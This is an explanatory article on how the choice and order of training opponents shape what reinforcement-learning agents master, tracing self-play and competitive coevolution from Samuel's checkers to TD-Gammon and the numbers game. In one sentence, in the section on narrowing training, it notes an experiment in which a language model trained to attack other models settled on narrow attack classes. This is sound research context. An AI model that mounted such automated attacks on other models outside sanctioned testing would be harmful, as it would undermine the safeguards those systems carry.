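# How the order and content of opponents shape what learning agents master

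## How an agent's opponents become its training data

In reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many of the field's best-known results come from competitive games such as backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. The opponent's moves in these games help determine which situations the agent faces, so much of its training data depends on whom it plays. An agent that has only played cautious opponents has had no practice against reckless ones. The agent's wins and losses also tend to influence which opponents and tactics it faces next. Training can therefore concentrate on a few kinds of challenge and leave the agent weak against others.

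An agent's *policy* is its rule for acting. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes what the agent observes and gives each possible action a probability. In current systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Reward* is the score the environment returns, in a board game often +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.

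Human experts are few and slow, so developers often train an agent against copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. In current-policy self-play, the opponent is always the newest copy. Developers can also save copies periodically and draw opponents from this *opponent pool*. They usually do so because an agent can fit its policy so closely to the current opponent that the policy fails against others, a problem described in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020), a study of automated intrusion prevention. Some systems combine the two methods. OpenAI Five, which beat the professional team OG at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

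### Data that change with the learner

In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct answer, and the distribution of examples stays the same as the predictor changes. If a program that labels photographs gets every cat wrong, the next batch still contains as many cats as before, so the errors recur until training removes them. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the reward function stays the same but the distribution of experience changes with the policy. For example, a chess agent that gives up opening with the queen's pawn also gives up the positions that follow from it.

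The *training distribution* is the mix of situations an agent learns from, including how often each occurs. A reinforcement learner produces part of this mix itself. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that self-play methods "teach themselves which examples to learn from". But Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ray Interference* that an incompetent agent generates little relevant data, so it learns slowly where it most needs to learn.

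An agent's opponent supplies part of its training data. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent that trained for the card game only against a fixed, scripted player was weaker than one trained by self-play against its current policy. The researchers hypothesize that the scripted player kept steering games into the same parts of the game tree.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two agents with the same configuration, one trained with self-play and the other only against a single baseline opponent. Over 20 matches, the agent without self-play beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 to 0.1. Against the self-play agent, it lost by an average of 14.3 to 0.7. The researchers had expected its learned model of the game, which generates imagined play for practice, to prepare it for unfamiliar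 strategies, but they concluded that it had not. Although the experiment compared only one agent of each kind, luck is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

### Two routes from success to a narrow diet

Suppose an attacker and a defender learn against each other. A *threat type* is a class of attacking strategies that win in the same way and require the same defence. Early success by either player can narrow the training distribution.

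An attacker that learns from reward starts by repeating whichever attack happened to work first. The learning algorithm makes a rewarded attack more probable, so the attacker uses it more and earns further rewards. Attacks that the attacker has not yet learned to carry out seldom succeed, so they are seldom reinforced. The defender then trains on near-identical attacks and has little occasion to develop any other defence. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers trained a language model to attack other models, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks if it faced only one defender.

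The defender route begins later, once the defender has beaten a threat. A sensible attacker drops a tactic that no longer works, so the defender stops facing it. The skill that defeated it is then neither practiced nor tested. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) describes the same drift in agents that drive or fly. As these agents improve, they run into the situations they handle badly less often, and data on those situations becomes harder to gather. Song considers the last 10% of situations often far harder to train for than the first 90%. The defender route therefore reduces practice on an agent's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

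OpenAI Five's training system lowered a past version's score each time the current agent beat it, and rarely chose low-scoring versions as opponents. This rule is reasonable because easy wins teach very little. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) derives this from the Elo model, the rating system of chess, in which the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in rating. The learning signal is proportional to the slope of that curve, which is itself proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. That product is 0.25 in an even match and 0.0099 when the agent wins 99 games in 100, about one twenty-fifth as much. Skipping beaten opponents saves computing time, but the system no longer checks whether the agent can still beat them.

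### Two attacks, worked through

A small model illustrates both routes. An attack of type i succeeds with probability a_i(1 − d_i), where a_i is the attacker's skill at that attack and d_i is the defender's skill at stopping it, both between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two types, A and B. At first the defender is equally poor against both, with d_A = d_B = 0.2, and the attacker is slightly better at A, with a_A = 0.5 and a_B = 0.4. A therefore succeeds with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.32. The attacker picks A, so both sides practise it for a while and their skills at B don't change.

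| | Attacker's skill | Defender's skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after training on A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B, after training on A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| B, used by a practised outsider | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| A, after further training | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.27 |

The defender has tripled its skill against A, but A still wins slightly more often than B, so the attacker keeps using A. In training, the defender loses 36% of its contests and is improving, but an outsider who has practised B to a skill level of 0.9 would beat it 72% of the time.

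Real learners seldom drop an option altogether. If the attacker still uses B in 5 of every 100 attacks, those 5 produce 1.6 successes on average, while the 95 attacks of type A produce 34.2. An algorithm that learns from successes then has about 21 successful examples of A for each one of B, although the two attacks succeed at nearly the same rate.

The narrowing can also correct itself. Practice keeps raising d_A, and A stops being the better choice once 0.9(1 − d_A) falls below 0.32, which happens when d_A passes about 0.64. By the time d_A reaches 0.7, A yields only 0.27, so the attacker has switched to B and the defender can begin to learn it. Wallace and colleagues observed something similar in OpenAI's experiments, where attackers moved on to new approaches after the defender had patched the old ones.

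This correction is not guaranteed. If the defender's learning levels off at d_A = 0.6, the attacker never has a reason to leave A. If the attacker's skill at B decayed from disuse to 0.2, B would yield 0.16, and A would remain the better choice until d_A passed 0.82. The attacker also has to try B often enough to find out what it yields.

Even after the attacker switches successfully to B, the defender can lose its skill against A because it no longer gets practice. Suppose that skill slips from 0.7 to 0.4 while the defender learns B, and the attacker's own skill at A fades to 0.3. The attacker would now succeed 18% of the time with A. If its skill at B has settled at 0.9 and the defender's at 0.7, it succeeds 27% of the time with B, so it does not return to A and the defender's loss stays hidden. An outsider with a skill of 0.9 at A would succeed 54% of the time, twice as often as the original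 attacker did when it left A.

The model represents each skill as a separate number that changes only with practice or neglect. Real skills overlap, so learning to stop A may help or harm the defence against B.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the even score

In the two-attack model, the defender has an obvious way to improve, which is to raise both skills. In some games there is no such obvious way. A game is *transitive* if, whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. In the simplest case, each player has a rating and the result is the difference between the two ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the best policy is then the same whichever opponent an agent trains against, because whatever improves the result against one opponent improves it against all.

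Rock-paper-scissors is the standard *non-transitive* game. An agent that starts with rock and trains by current-policy self-play learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but after three rounds the agent is back at rock. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) says that a population in this condition "chases its own tail". This kind of self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest version also beats all earlier ones, which is false in rock-paper-scissors.

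Most games lie between the extremes. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game, one in which each player's gain is the other's loss, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They expect cycles mainly where players move simultaneously or lack some of the information. Yet *JiangJun* (2023) reports rock-paper-scissors cycles in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where players take turns and see the whole board. In matches between saved versions of a self-play agent, with at least 100 games per pair, cycles were most common among versions of middling strength and rarer among weaker and stronger ones.

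The balance between the two parts affects how much the choice of opponent matters. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested a language-model agent in two Minecraft team games. In the game where the opposing team's strategy hardly affected the agent's own task, self-play improved the average score difference against a set of built-in opponents from −8 to −1.8 points. In the other game, where the opposing team's strategy mattered a great deal, self-play worsened the difference from 3 to −5.2 points. Each evaluation used only one episode per opponent, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the contrast matches the theory's prediction.

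Self-play is also a poor measure of strength. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) notes that a policy's win rate against itself is always 50%. By symmetry, this holds for beginners and masters alike. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock breaks even against its copy, and so does an agent that picks each move a third of the time. An opponent who always plays paper beats the rock player every time but only breaks even, on average, against the mixed player. The two agents differ in *exploitability*, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against a strategy compared with equilibrium play, and scores against a copy don't measure it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone, and in this game it is for both players to use the even mix.

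*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows the problem in a small game. Two agents with separate networks compete to paint tiles on a ten-by-ten grid, and each can lock a tile so that the other cannot take it back. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 episodes it won only 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50% throughout. Singh calls the result a Nash equilibrium between two specialised policies, but it cannot be an equilibrium of the whole game, because an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

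The collapse occurred in a single run of a single game. Singh then replaced the partner with the random player in 20% of episodes, and the average win rate against the random player over ten runs was 77.1%. This result is weaker than it looks because the agent had now trained against the test opponent, which was no longer a *held-out opponent*, one that the agent meets only in testing. A matrix of results between saved versions is more informative than a single self-play score because it shows cycles and lost skills, but it still covers only opponents that the training run produced.

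### Several names for the problem

The phenomenon has no single standard name. Researchers who evolve competing programs call it *focusing*, or overspecialisation, when a program comes to beat some of its opponents and neglects the others, and *forgetting* when programs lose the ability to beat an opponent as evolution continues. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) defines both terms. The OpenAI Five researchers wrote of *strategy collapse*, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to defeat its immediate past version. Singh uses *competitive overfitting* for a pair of agents that adapt only to each other. Others use no special term. For example, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play as prone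 to overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions.

Focusing and forgetting overlap, but an agent can forget only a skill it once had, such as the defence against A that fell from 0.7 to 0.4. Focusing can leave a skill at its starting level, as when d_B stayed at 0.2 in the two-attack model. A test at the end of training shows a weak defence in either case, so researchers need copies of the agent from earlier in the run to tell which happened.

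### Content, order and learner

An agent's weakness against one type of threat is also not enough to identify the cause. The agent may have met too few opponents of that type, which is a problem of content. It may have met enough of them but at a bad time, such as after it had committed to another way of playing, which is a problem of order. Or the content and order may both have been reasonable, but the agent stored what it learned in a way that let one skill overwrite another.

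Each explanation calls for a different experiment. The air hockey comparison mainly tests content, because the opponents changed while the configuration stayed the same. To isolate order, a researcher would have to give two identical learners the same opponents, equally often, in different sequences. Self-play studies rarely do this, because changing the rule for choosing opponents usually changes both which opponents appear and when. The Big 2 researchers found that self-play against the current policy worked slightly better than drawing opponents from a pool of earlier saved versions. They attribute this to order, since the current policy is a weak opponent early in training and a stronger one later. But the pool also changed how often the agent met each opponent, so their result cannot separate order from content. They add that the pool's variety might help in longer training.

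Schaul and colleagues isolated the learner's role by holding the task fixed and changing how the program stored its knowledge. The task was deliberately tiny, with two situations that each had their own correct action. When both situations shared a parameter and the learner trained on its own behaviour, progress on one tended to hold back the other, and learning often stalled for long stretches. Separate storage for each situation removed the effect. The effect also disappeared when the situations still shared a parameter but the training data no longer depended on what the learner had learned, because it was either given the correct answers or made to choose actions uniformly at random.

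## Choosing a trainer for early game programs, 1959 to 1998

Programmers had to choose practice opponents for learning programs as early as the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a program at IBM that learned to play checkers. His article *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two learning methods, each of which left the program good at some phases of the game and bad at others.

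### Samuel's two checkers learners

With either method, the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as the advantage in pieces. In *rote learning*, the weights stayed fixed and the program stored the positions it met and their scores. When a stored position turned up at the edge of a later search, its score already reflected several further moves, so the program in effect looked further ahead. In learning by *generalisation*, the program adjusted the weights instead of storing positions.

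Samuel's generalisation method relied on self-play. He first let the program learn while playing both sides, with little success, and then split it into two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its weights, so Alpha usually played against a recent copy of itself. After Alpha had lost about three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get it out of a dead end.

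Alpha learned by comparing a position's score with the score that its look-ahead gave one turn later. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. But an opponent's blunder also raises the later score, and Alpha then credited its own position for the mistake. Samuel wrote that the program was "frequently fooled by bad play", and he made the adjustments smaller when the score rose than when it fell.

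In the first series of 28 games, before that change, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and the ranking of its features kept shifting. In the second series, after this and three other changes, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier. Samuel cautioned against a strict comparison. A programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during part of the second series, so for a while Alpha was improving against an opponent that did not change.

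Checkers has no element of chance, so two similar players can easily repeat much the same game. In the first 14 games, Samuel had Beta cycle twice through seven different opening moves, an early case of a designer adding variety to self-play by hand.

The rote learner, with about 53,000 stored positions, imitated master play in the opening and avoided most obvious endgame traps. Its middle game stayed poor, and Samuel estimated it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve there. The generalising learner soon played a good middle game, but its openings were weak. After 28 games it still could not win a standard endgame, two kings against one in a "double corner".

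Samuel attributed the difference to how each program stored what it learned. Rote learning helped most when an action's results were slow to appear or when play needed a specialised technique. Generalisation helped most when there were many possible arrangements of pieces and results came quickly. That is plausible, but the two programs had also trained on different sets of checkers games. The rote learner had played against itself and many people, including several checkers masters, and had followed published games, including endgames. The generalising learner had played all 28 of its games against Beta. Its weak openings and endgames could therefore be due to its trainer as well as its method.

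### Epstein's four trainers

In *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein (1994) compared four ways of training Hoyle, a program that learns two-player board games in which both players can see everything. Hoyle practised against a perfect player, against a fallible player that erred at random e% of the time, against itself, and under a mixed scheme that Epstein called *lesson and practice*.

A learner can safely copy every move a perfect player makes, but Epstein concluded that training against one is too narrow a preparation, because it leads the program repeatedly down the same few paths, however good they are. In tic-tac-toe, for example, if the learner opens in the centre, the second player can hold the draw by replying in a corner, but a reply on an edge loses against correct play. A perfect trainer therefore never replies on an edge. The learner could play a thousand training games from this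 opening without seeing four of the eight possible replies, and might then fail to beat a weak opponent who chose one of them.

A learner's score against a perfect player also doesn't show whether it can exploit mistakes. In a game that always ends in a draw under good play, the learner can do no better than draw, and it can do that without knowing how to take advantage of an opponent's errors.

Random errors by the trainer would bring some of those missing positions into training, but Epstein found this variety unreliable. A simple calculation may explain why. Suppose an important position arises only after the trainer makes two particular bad moves, and the learner gets useful practice there only if the trainer then plays its next six moves well. Each turn, the trainer has five legal moves, one of them best, and an error means picking one of the five at random. With e written as a fraction,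 each of the two bad moves has probability e/5. The trainer plays the best move with probability 1 − 0.8e, because one error in five picks it by chance. The chance of useful practice in a game is then (e/5)² × (1 − 0.8e)⁶.

| Trainer's error rate | Chance of the two bad moves | Chance of six good moves afterwards | Games per useful visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | 61% | about 4,100 |
| 31% | 0.38% | 18% | about 1,400 |
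| 50% | 1% | 4.7% | about 2,100 |

An error rate of about 31% is the best available here, and it still gives useful practice only once in about 1,400 games. Games seldom reach the position at a lower rate, and although they reach it more often at a higher one, the trainer is then too weak to show the learner good play there. This hardly matters in a short game such as tic-tac-toe, because a single error can reach most of the missing positions. The problem grows quickly with the number of moves that must go a certain way.

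A program that trains against a copy of itself needs no expert, but neither side plays moves that the learner has wrongly dismissed. If the learner misses a winning reply, its copy misses it too, and no game exposes the fault. Epstein's results suggest that a program that directs its own training may overlook important situations for this kind of reason.

Lesson and practice training was particularly effective. The learner alternated short sessions against an expert with longer sessions against itself. The lessons brought it to positions that matter in strong play, and in practice it could try variations on them. Epstein describes this practice as knowledge-based, so a learner with less knowledge might gain less from it.

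The scheme also differs from the others in both content and order, because the learner plays against both an expert and itself, and the two alternate. Comparing this learner with one that had the same lessons and practice games, but all the lessons first, would show whether the alternation matters. Epstein's broader recommendation was for varied content. She argued for a wide range of training experience, with play at many levels, and noted that the variety can be inherent in the game or deliberately introduced.

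### Backgammon and its dice

Backgammon has plenty of variety of its own because the players roll dice before each move. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, chose it to test whether a neural network could learn a complex game from its own play. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he warned that a network trained on its own games would meet a different mix of positions when it played anyone else. He also warned that it might get stuck in "self-consistent but non-optimal strategies", in which each side's play makes sense only as an answer to the other's. He thought this more likely in the full game than in the final race, where the two sides have passed each other and the best move hardly depends on the opponent.

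The program that came out of this work was TD-Gammon, which Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes in full. Its network takes a board position and estimates the expected result. After each roll it scores every legal move and plays the one that is best for the side to move. The same network plays both sides, so this is current-policy self-play. "TD" stands for *temporal difference*, a family of methods that learn from the change between one estimate and the next. The weights change after each move by

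w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

Here w stands for the network's weights, Y(t) for its estimate at step t, and α for a small constant that sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇Y(k) shows how each weight affected the estimate at step k. The formula moves earlier estimates towards the latest one, and the constant λ, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for positions further back in the game. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Samuel's program had compared successive scores in a similar way, but its score was essentially a weighted sum of hand-made features. A network with a layer of "hidden" units can also learn how the value of one feature depends on others.

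The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 between people. Even so, a network given only the raw positions of the pieces reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, roughly matching Neurogammon. That earlier program of Tesauro's had learned from a database of expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, the self-taught network played better than every earlier program. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games against leading human players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

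Tesauro suggested that self-play could do better than learning from experts partly because a learner that imitates an expert may steer into complicated positions that the expert can handle and the learner cannot. Epstein found a different drawback in perfect trainers, which exposed the learner to too few kinds of position.

He gave much of the credit to the dice. There are 21 distinct rolls, so three consecutive rolls have 9,261 possible sequences, and the network's games reached many positions that its own choice of moves would never have produced. A fallible trainer adds variety by making random errors, which weaken its play, whereas dice add variety while both sides play as well as they can.

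But the dice help in other ways, which makes it hard to say how much of the success was due to variety. Together with the rule that pieces normally move only forward, they ensure that even a game between random players eventually ends and produces a result to learn from. The dice also mean that a small change on the board usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, a small change can turn a won position into a lost one, and Tesauro expected a value function with such abrupt changes to be harder to learn.

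In a game without dice, he warned, self-play might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself. He cited Samuel's checkers work and research on Go as cases where self-play had gone wrong. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski had to add randomness by having their program choose its moves by chance, at first with almost no preference and later increasingly favoring the moves it rated best. A network with no special structure still needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program. Better-structured networks and training strategies greatly improved on this result, so lack of variety was only part of the difficulty.

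### A simpler learner on the same game

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair suspected that backgammon itself, more than temporal-difference learning, explained TD-Gammon's success. They made the case first in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* and then in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998). To test the idea, they trained a network of about 4,000 parameters by hill-climbing, one of the crudest methods available. They began with a "champion" whose weights were all zero. A challenger, made by slightly and randomly changing the champion's weights, played a short match against it. If the challenger won enough games, the champion's weights moved a little toward the challenger's. This method kept only one champion, while other researchers at the time were evolving whole populations of opponents.

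The hill-climber typically won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program, and one run reached 45%. Pollack and Blair judged this similar to the skill of Tesauro's 1992 networks. If so, the learning rule could not have been essential to reaching that level.

Pollack and Blair explained this by treating learning itself as a "meta-game" in which two learners can settle into an arrangement that stops both from improving. They might draw every game, or keep playing the same kind of game so that neither exposes the other's weaknesses in other kinds of play. Pollack and Blair argued that backgammon prevents such arrangements because it has no draws and the dice keep disrupting any routine.

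Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, disputed the claim of similar skill. He tested each of his 1992 networks in 10,000 games against Pubeval. The one closest in design to Pollack and Blair's, with 20 hidden units, won nearly 56%. He estimated that the gap between this and their network's 40–45% equals about 400 to 550 points in the human tournament rating system, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. If anything, the comparison understated his network's skill, because the network had learned to play for double-value wins as well as ordinary ones, while the benchmark counted all wins equally.

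Tesauro also suggested, as a working hypothesis, that the gap arose because the hill-climber's hidden units added almost nothing. Pubeval scores a position with a simple weighted sum of what is on the board, so a network that had learned how features interact ought to beat it, but the hill-climber did not even match it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best result was 41%, and the weights were still very small when improvement stopped. A network with such small weights behaves almost exactly like a weighted sum. He thought that more training time or a smaller network might change the result.

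The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar skill, but much of Pollack and Blair's argument about the game still holds. Tesauro had reported in 1995 that a weighted sum already plays backgammon better than a typical human beginner, and that his networks learned such a sum first. He also agreed that the hill-climber's success was surprising. The two sets of results are consistent if even a crude self-play learner can get that far in backgammon and only a better learning rule can go further.

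Neither comparison directly tested the effect of the dice, because both methods learned with ordinary dice. A direct test would train the same learner twice, once with ordinary dice and once with a few fixed sequences of rolls, and then have both versions play opponents in games with ordinary dice.

### Adding variety to games without dice

By the end of the 1990s, Epstein, Tesauro, and Pollack and Blair all held that whether self-play gave a learner enough variety could depend on the game. In games where it did not, the designer had to add variety. Samuel had forced different openings, Epstein recommended opponents at many levels, and Tesauro proposed random starting positions or some randomness in choosing moves. Later researchers also mixed random opponents into self-play.

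Epstein's finding that random variety is unreliable does not necessarily conflict with Tesauro's proposals, because the effect of randomness depends on where it is introduced. A random starting position lets both sides play at full strength from the first move, so it avoids the trade-off between variety and competence in the table above. However, many such positions may never arise in real play.

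Tesauro may have already seen this in his 1992 experiments on the last stage of backgammon, when players remove their pieces from the board. He started each training game with the pieces placed at random and tested the networks on positions from games he had played himself. Their estimates of who would win improved throughout training, but their choice of moves usually peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then got worse. He thought the difference between training and test positions might be responsible. He also considered that the networks might have learned to predict results accurately, which is a different skill from picking the best move.

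## Evolving opponents against each other, from 1990

Samuel, Epstein and Tesauro varied their programs' practice by hand, changing the openings, trainers or starting positions. In 1990 the computer scientist Daniel Hillis published another approach, in which the practice problems evolve alongside the programs that have to solve them. Researchers call this *competitive coevolution*.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate program in a population on a fixed task. This score is the candidate's *fitness*. Candidates with high fitness leave more offspring, which are copies with small random changes called mutations, and the process repeats. Competitive coevolution replaces the fixed task with a second population. In each generation, every candidate plays a sample of candidates from the other population, and its fitness is the share of contests it wins. Both populations then reproduce,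 and their offspring play each other in the next generation.

When opponents evolve against each other, an individual's fitness depends only on its current rivals. A skill that beat the rivals of fifty generations ago adds nothing to its score unless a current rival still tests that skill. Researchers also can't compare scores across generations, because scores can stay even while the populations improve or decline, as in self-play.

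### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis wanted short *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that has to sort every possible list. Each comparison checks the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on coevolution, gives an example for four numbers, in positions 0 to 3. The network compares positions 1 and 2, then 0 and 3, then 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and then 1 and 2 again. If the list is 4, 9, 8, 2, the first comparison changes it to 4, 8, 9, 2 and the second to 2, 8, 9, 4. The third changes nothing, the fourth gives 2, 8, 4, 9, and the last gives 2, 4, 8, 9.

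Without its last comparison, this network would still sort 16 of the 24 possible orderings, so a random test list would expose the fault only a third of the time. The network fails when the two smallest numbers are in positions 0 and 3, or positions 1 and 2. If test lists gain fitness when networks fail to sort them, lists like these will soon fill the population.

Hillis treated the networks as hosts and the test lists as parasites, terms that later researchers kept. He was looking for a network that sorted 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible. The best one known, which a mathematician had found by hand in the 1960s, used 60. Evolution against random lists produced a network with 64. After a few generations most networks sorted most of the random lists, so the tests hardly distinguished one network from another. Evolution against parasites produced a network with 61. The parasites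 changed both which lists the networks were tested on and when the hard ones appeared, so the result doesn't show whether content or order made the difference.

### Four ways to fail

Later attempts often went wrong, and researchers gave names to the ways in which they did.

*Cycling* occurs when populations keep returning to strategies they have used before. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) coevolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, each player defined by its probabilities of choosing the three moves. The populations took about 40 generations to cycle through all three moves.

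Cartlidge illustrates *focusing* with a population of tennis players whose opponents have slow reactions. Hitting harder wins points, so the players keep gaining power but neglect accuracy, agility and stamina. They are then badly prepared for an all-round opponent.

In *disengagement*, one population wins so completely that scores no longer separate better individuals from worse ones in either population. If every list defeats every network, a network one comparison short of perfect scores zero, the same as a useless one. With no differences in score to select on, harmful mutations build up in both populations.

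The tennis players can also suffer from *forgetting*. If their opponents stop hitting lobs, selection no longer removes mutations that weaken the overhead smash, so the smash gets worse. Forgetting can happen without cycling, but it makes cycling easier because a strategy that was beaten long ago can start to win again.

Other lists include the kind of collusion that Pollack and Blair described. In Cartlidge's example, two populations of chess players deliberately lose every game they play as Black, so every player scores 50%.

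These failures are difficult to tell apart in a real run. One common method is to save the best individual of each generation and play it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. If the populations cycle regularly, the grid of results should show regular diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such grids in the literature, and none had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern that some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can also produce the tartan pattern, so these grids are weak evidence that cycling was common.

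Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, add that grids of champions reveal little about the rest of the population. They compare whole populations instead. For two populations of 25 over 1,000 generations, a complete comparison takes 625 million contests, while comparing only champions takes about one million. Researchers can reduce the number of contests by saving only some of the generations.

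### The numbers game

Watson and Pollack designed the *numbers game* so that researchers could watch these failures with an outside measure of progress. A player is a number or a list of numbers, and higher is always better, but the evolutionary algorithm receives only the winner of each contest.

In the simplest version, each player is a single number up to 100 and the higher number wins. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, summarise the experiments. With 25 players in each population and 15 opponents per player, both populations reached the maximum. With only one opponent per player, they periodically disengaged.

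In the other versions, a player has ten numbers, and only one of them decides each contest. The two players compare the number on which they differ most under one rule, and the number on which they differ least under another.

To illustrate the greatest-difference rule, suppose the learner starts at (5, 5, 5) and is replaced by any mutant that beats it.

| Player | Change from previous player | Deciding number | Total |
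|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | | | 15 |
| (8, 3, 3) | +3, −2, −2 | first | 14 |
| (6, 6, 1) | −2, +3, −2 | second | 13 |
| (4, 4, 4) | −2, −2, +3 | third | 12 |

Each new player improves on one number and gets worse on the other two. After three straight wins, the learner is worse on every number than at the start. The original (5, 5, 5) would beat it, which completes a cycle of four players.

Noble reports that with ten numbers, Watson and Pollack's populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and never produced true generalists. Noble presents this as focusing, but the table shows that the rule also allows cycles when there are three or more numbers, so the experiment can't separate focusing from cycling. With two numbers, the rule amounts to comparing totals, so cycles are impossible.

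Players can get worse faster under the least-difference rule. A player at (5, 5) loses to (6, 0) because the first numbers are closer together and 6 beats 5. Then (6, 0) loses to (1, 1) because the second numbers are closer and 1 beats 0. Noble notes that this rule can lower a population's true quality, and that genetic drift does not explain the decline.

A learner can still improve in a game with cycles. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed a hill-climber that keeps one player and replaces it with any random mutant that beats it. They proved that the hill-climber moves, on average, towards the centre of mass of the winning mutants.

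Their theorem makes it possible to calculate how much the cycles slow learning. For players with two numbers and mutations spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, each accepted mutation under the least-difference rule raises each number by about 0.12 on average, compared with about 0.30 in a game without cycles, where the higher total wins. The cycles therefore reduce the gain per accepted mutation by about 60%, but the learner still improves.

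The hill-climber does worse in some games. If the winning mutants balance out exactly, it wanders at random, and Funes and Pujals show that larger populations do not help. In a "deceptive" game, it drifts steadily towards players that lose to their own ancestors. Their proof of progress also assumes that the numbers can grow without limit. In a bounded space, the hill-climber may approach the best point but never settle there.

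### Focusing without cycles

Anthony Bucci and Jordan Pollack compared the two obstacles in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* (2003). They proved that a large class of coevolutionary problems can be rewritten as games of comparing numbers, so lessons from the simple numbers game apply beyond it. Their experiments showed that focusing in transitive games can hinder coevolutionary algorithms more than intransitivity does.

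This is a problem for the view that brittleness comes only from rock-paper-scissors structure. If that view were right, an agent would be safe in any game without cycles. That is true when a single rating decides every contest, but a game without cycles can still involve several separate skills.

A researcher who finds no cycles of winners among saved versions of an agent can't conclude that the agent has no neglected skills. For example, a pupil who is better at both maths and history passes every exam question that a weaker pupil passes, so no cycle can form. But if all the current questions are about maths, the pupils can still neglect history. Similarly, more skill was always better for the defender in the two-attack model, yet it neglected B.

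The learner also affects which obstacle does more harm. Funes and Pujals consider a form of the focusing game in which a challenger wins if it is higher on either of two numbers. Their hill-climber makes steady progress in this game too, gaining about 0.14 on each number per accepted mutation, by the same calculation as before. For this simple learner, focusing is no worse than the cycles of the least-difference rule.

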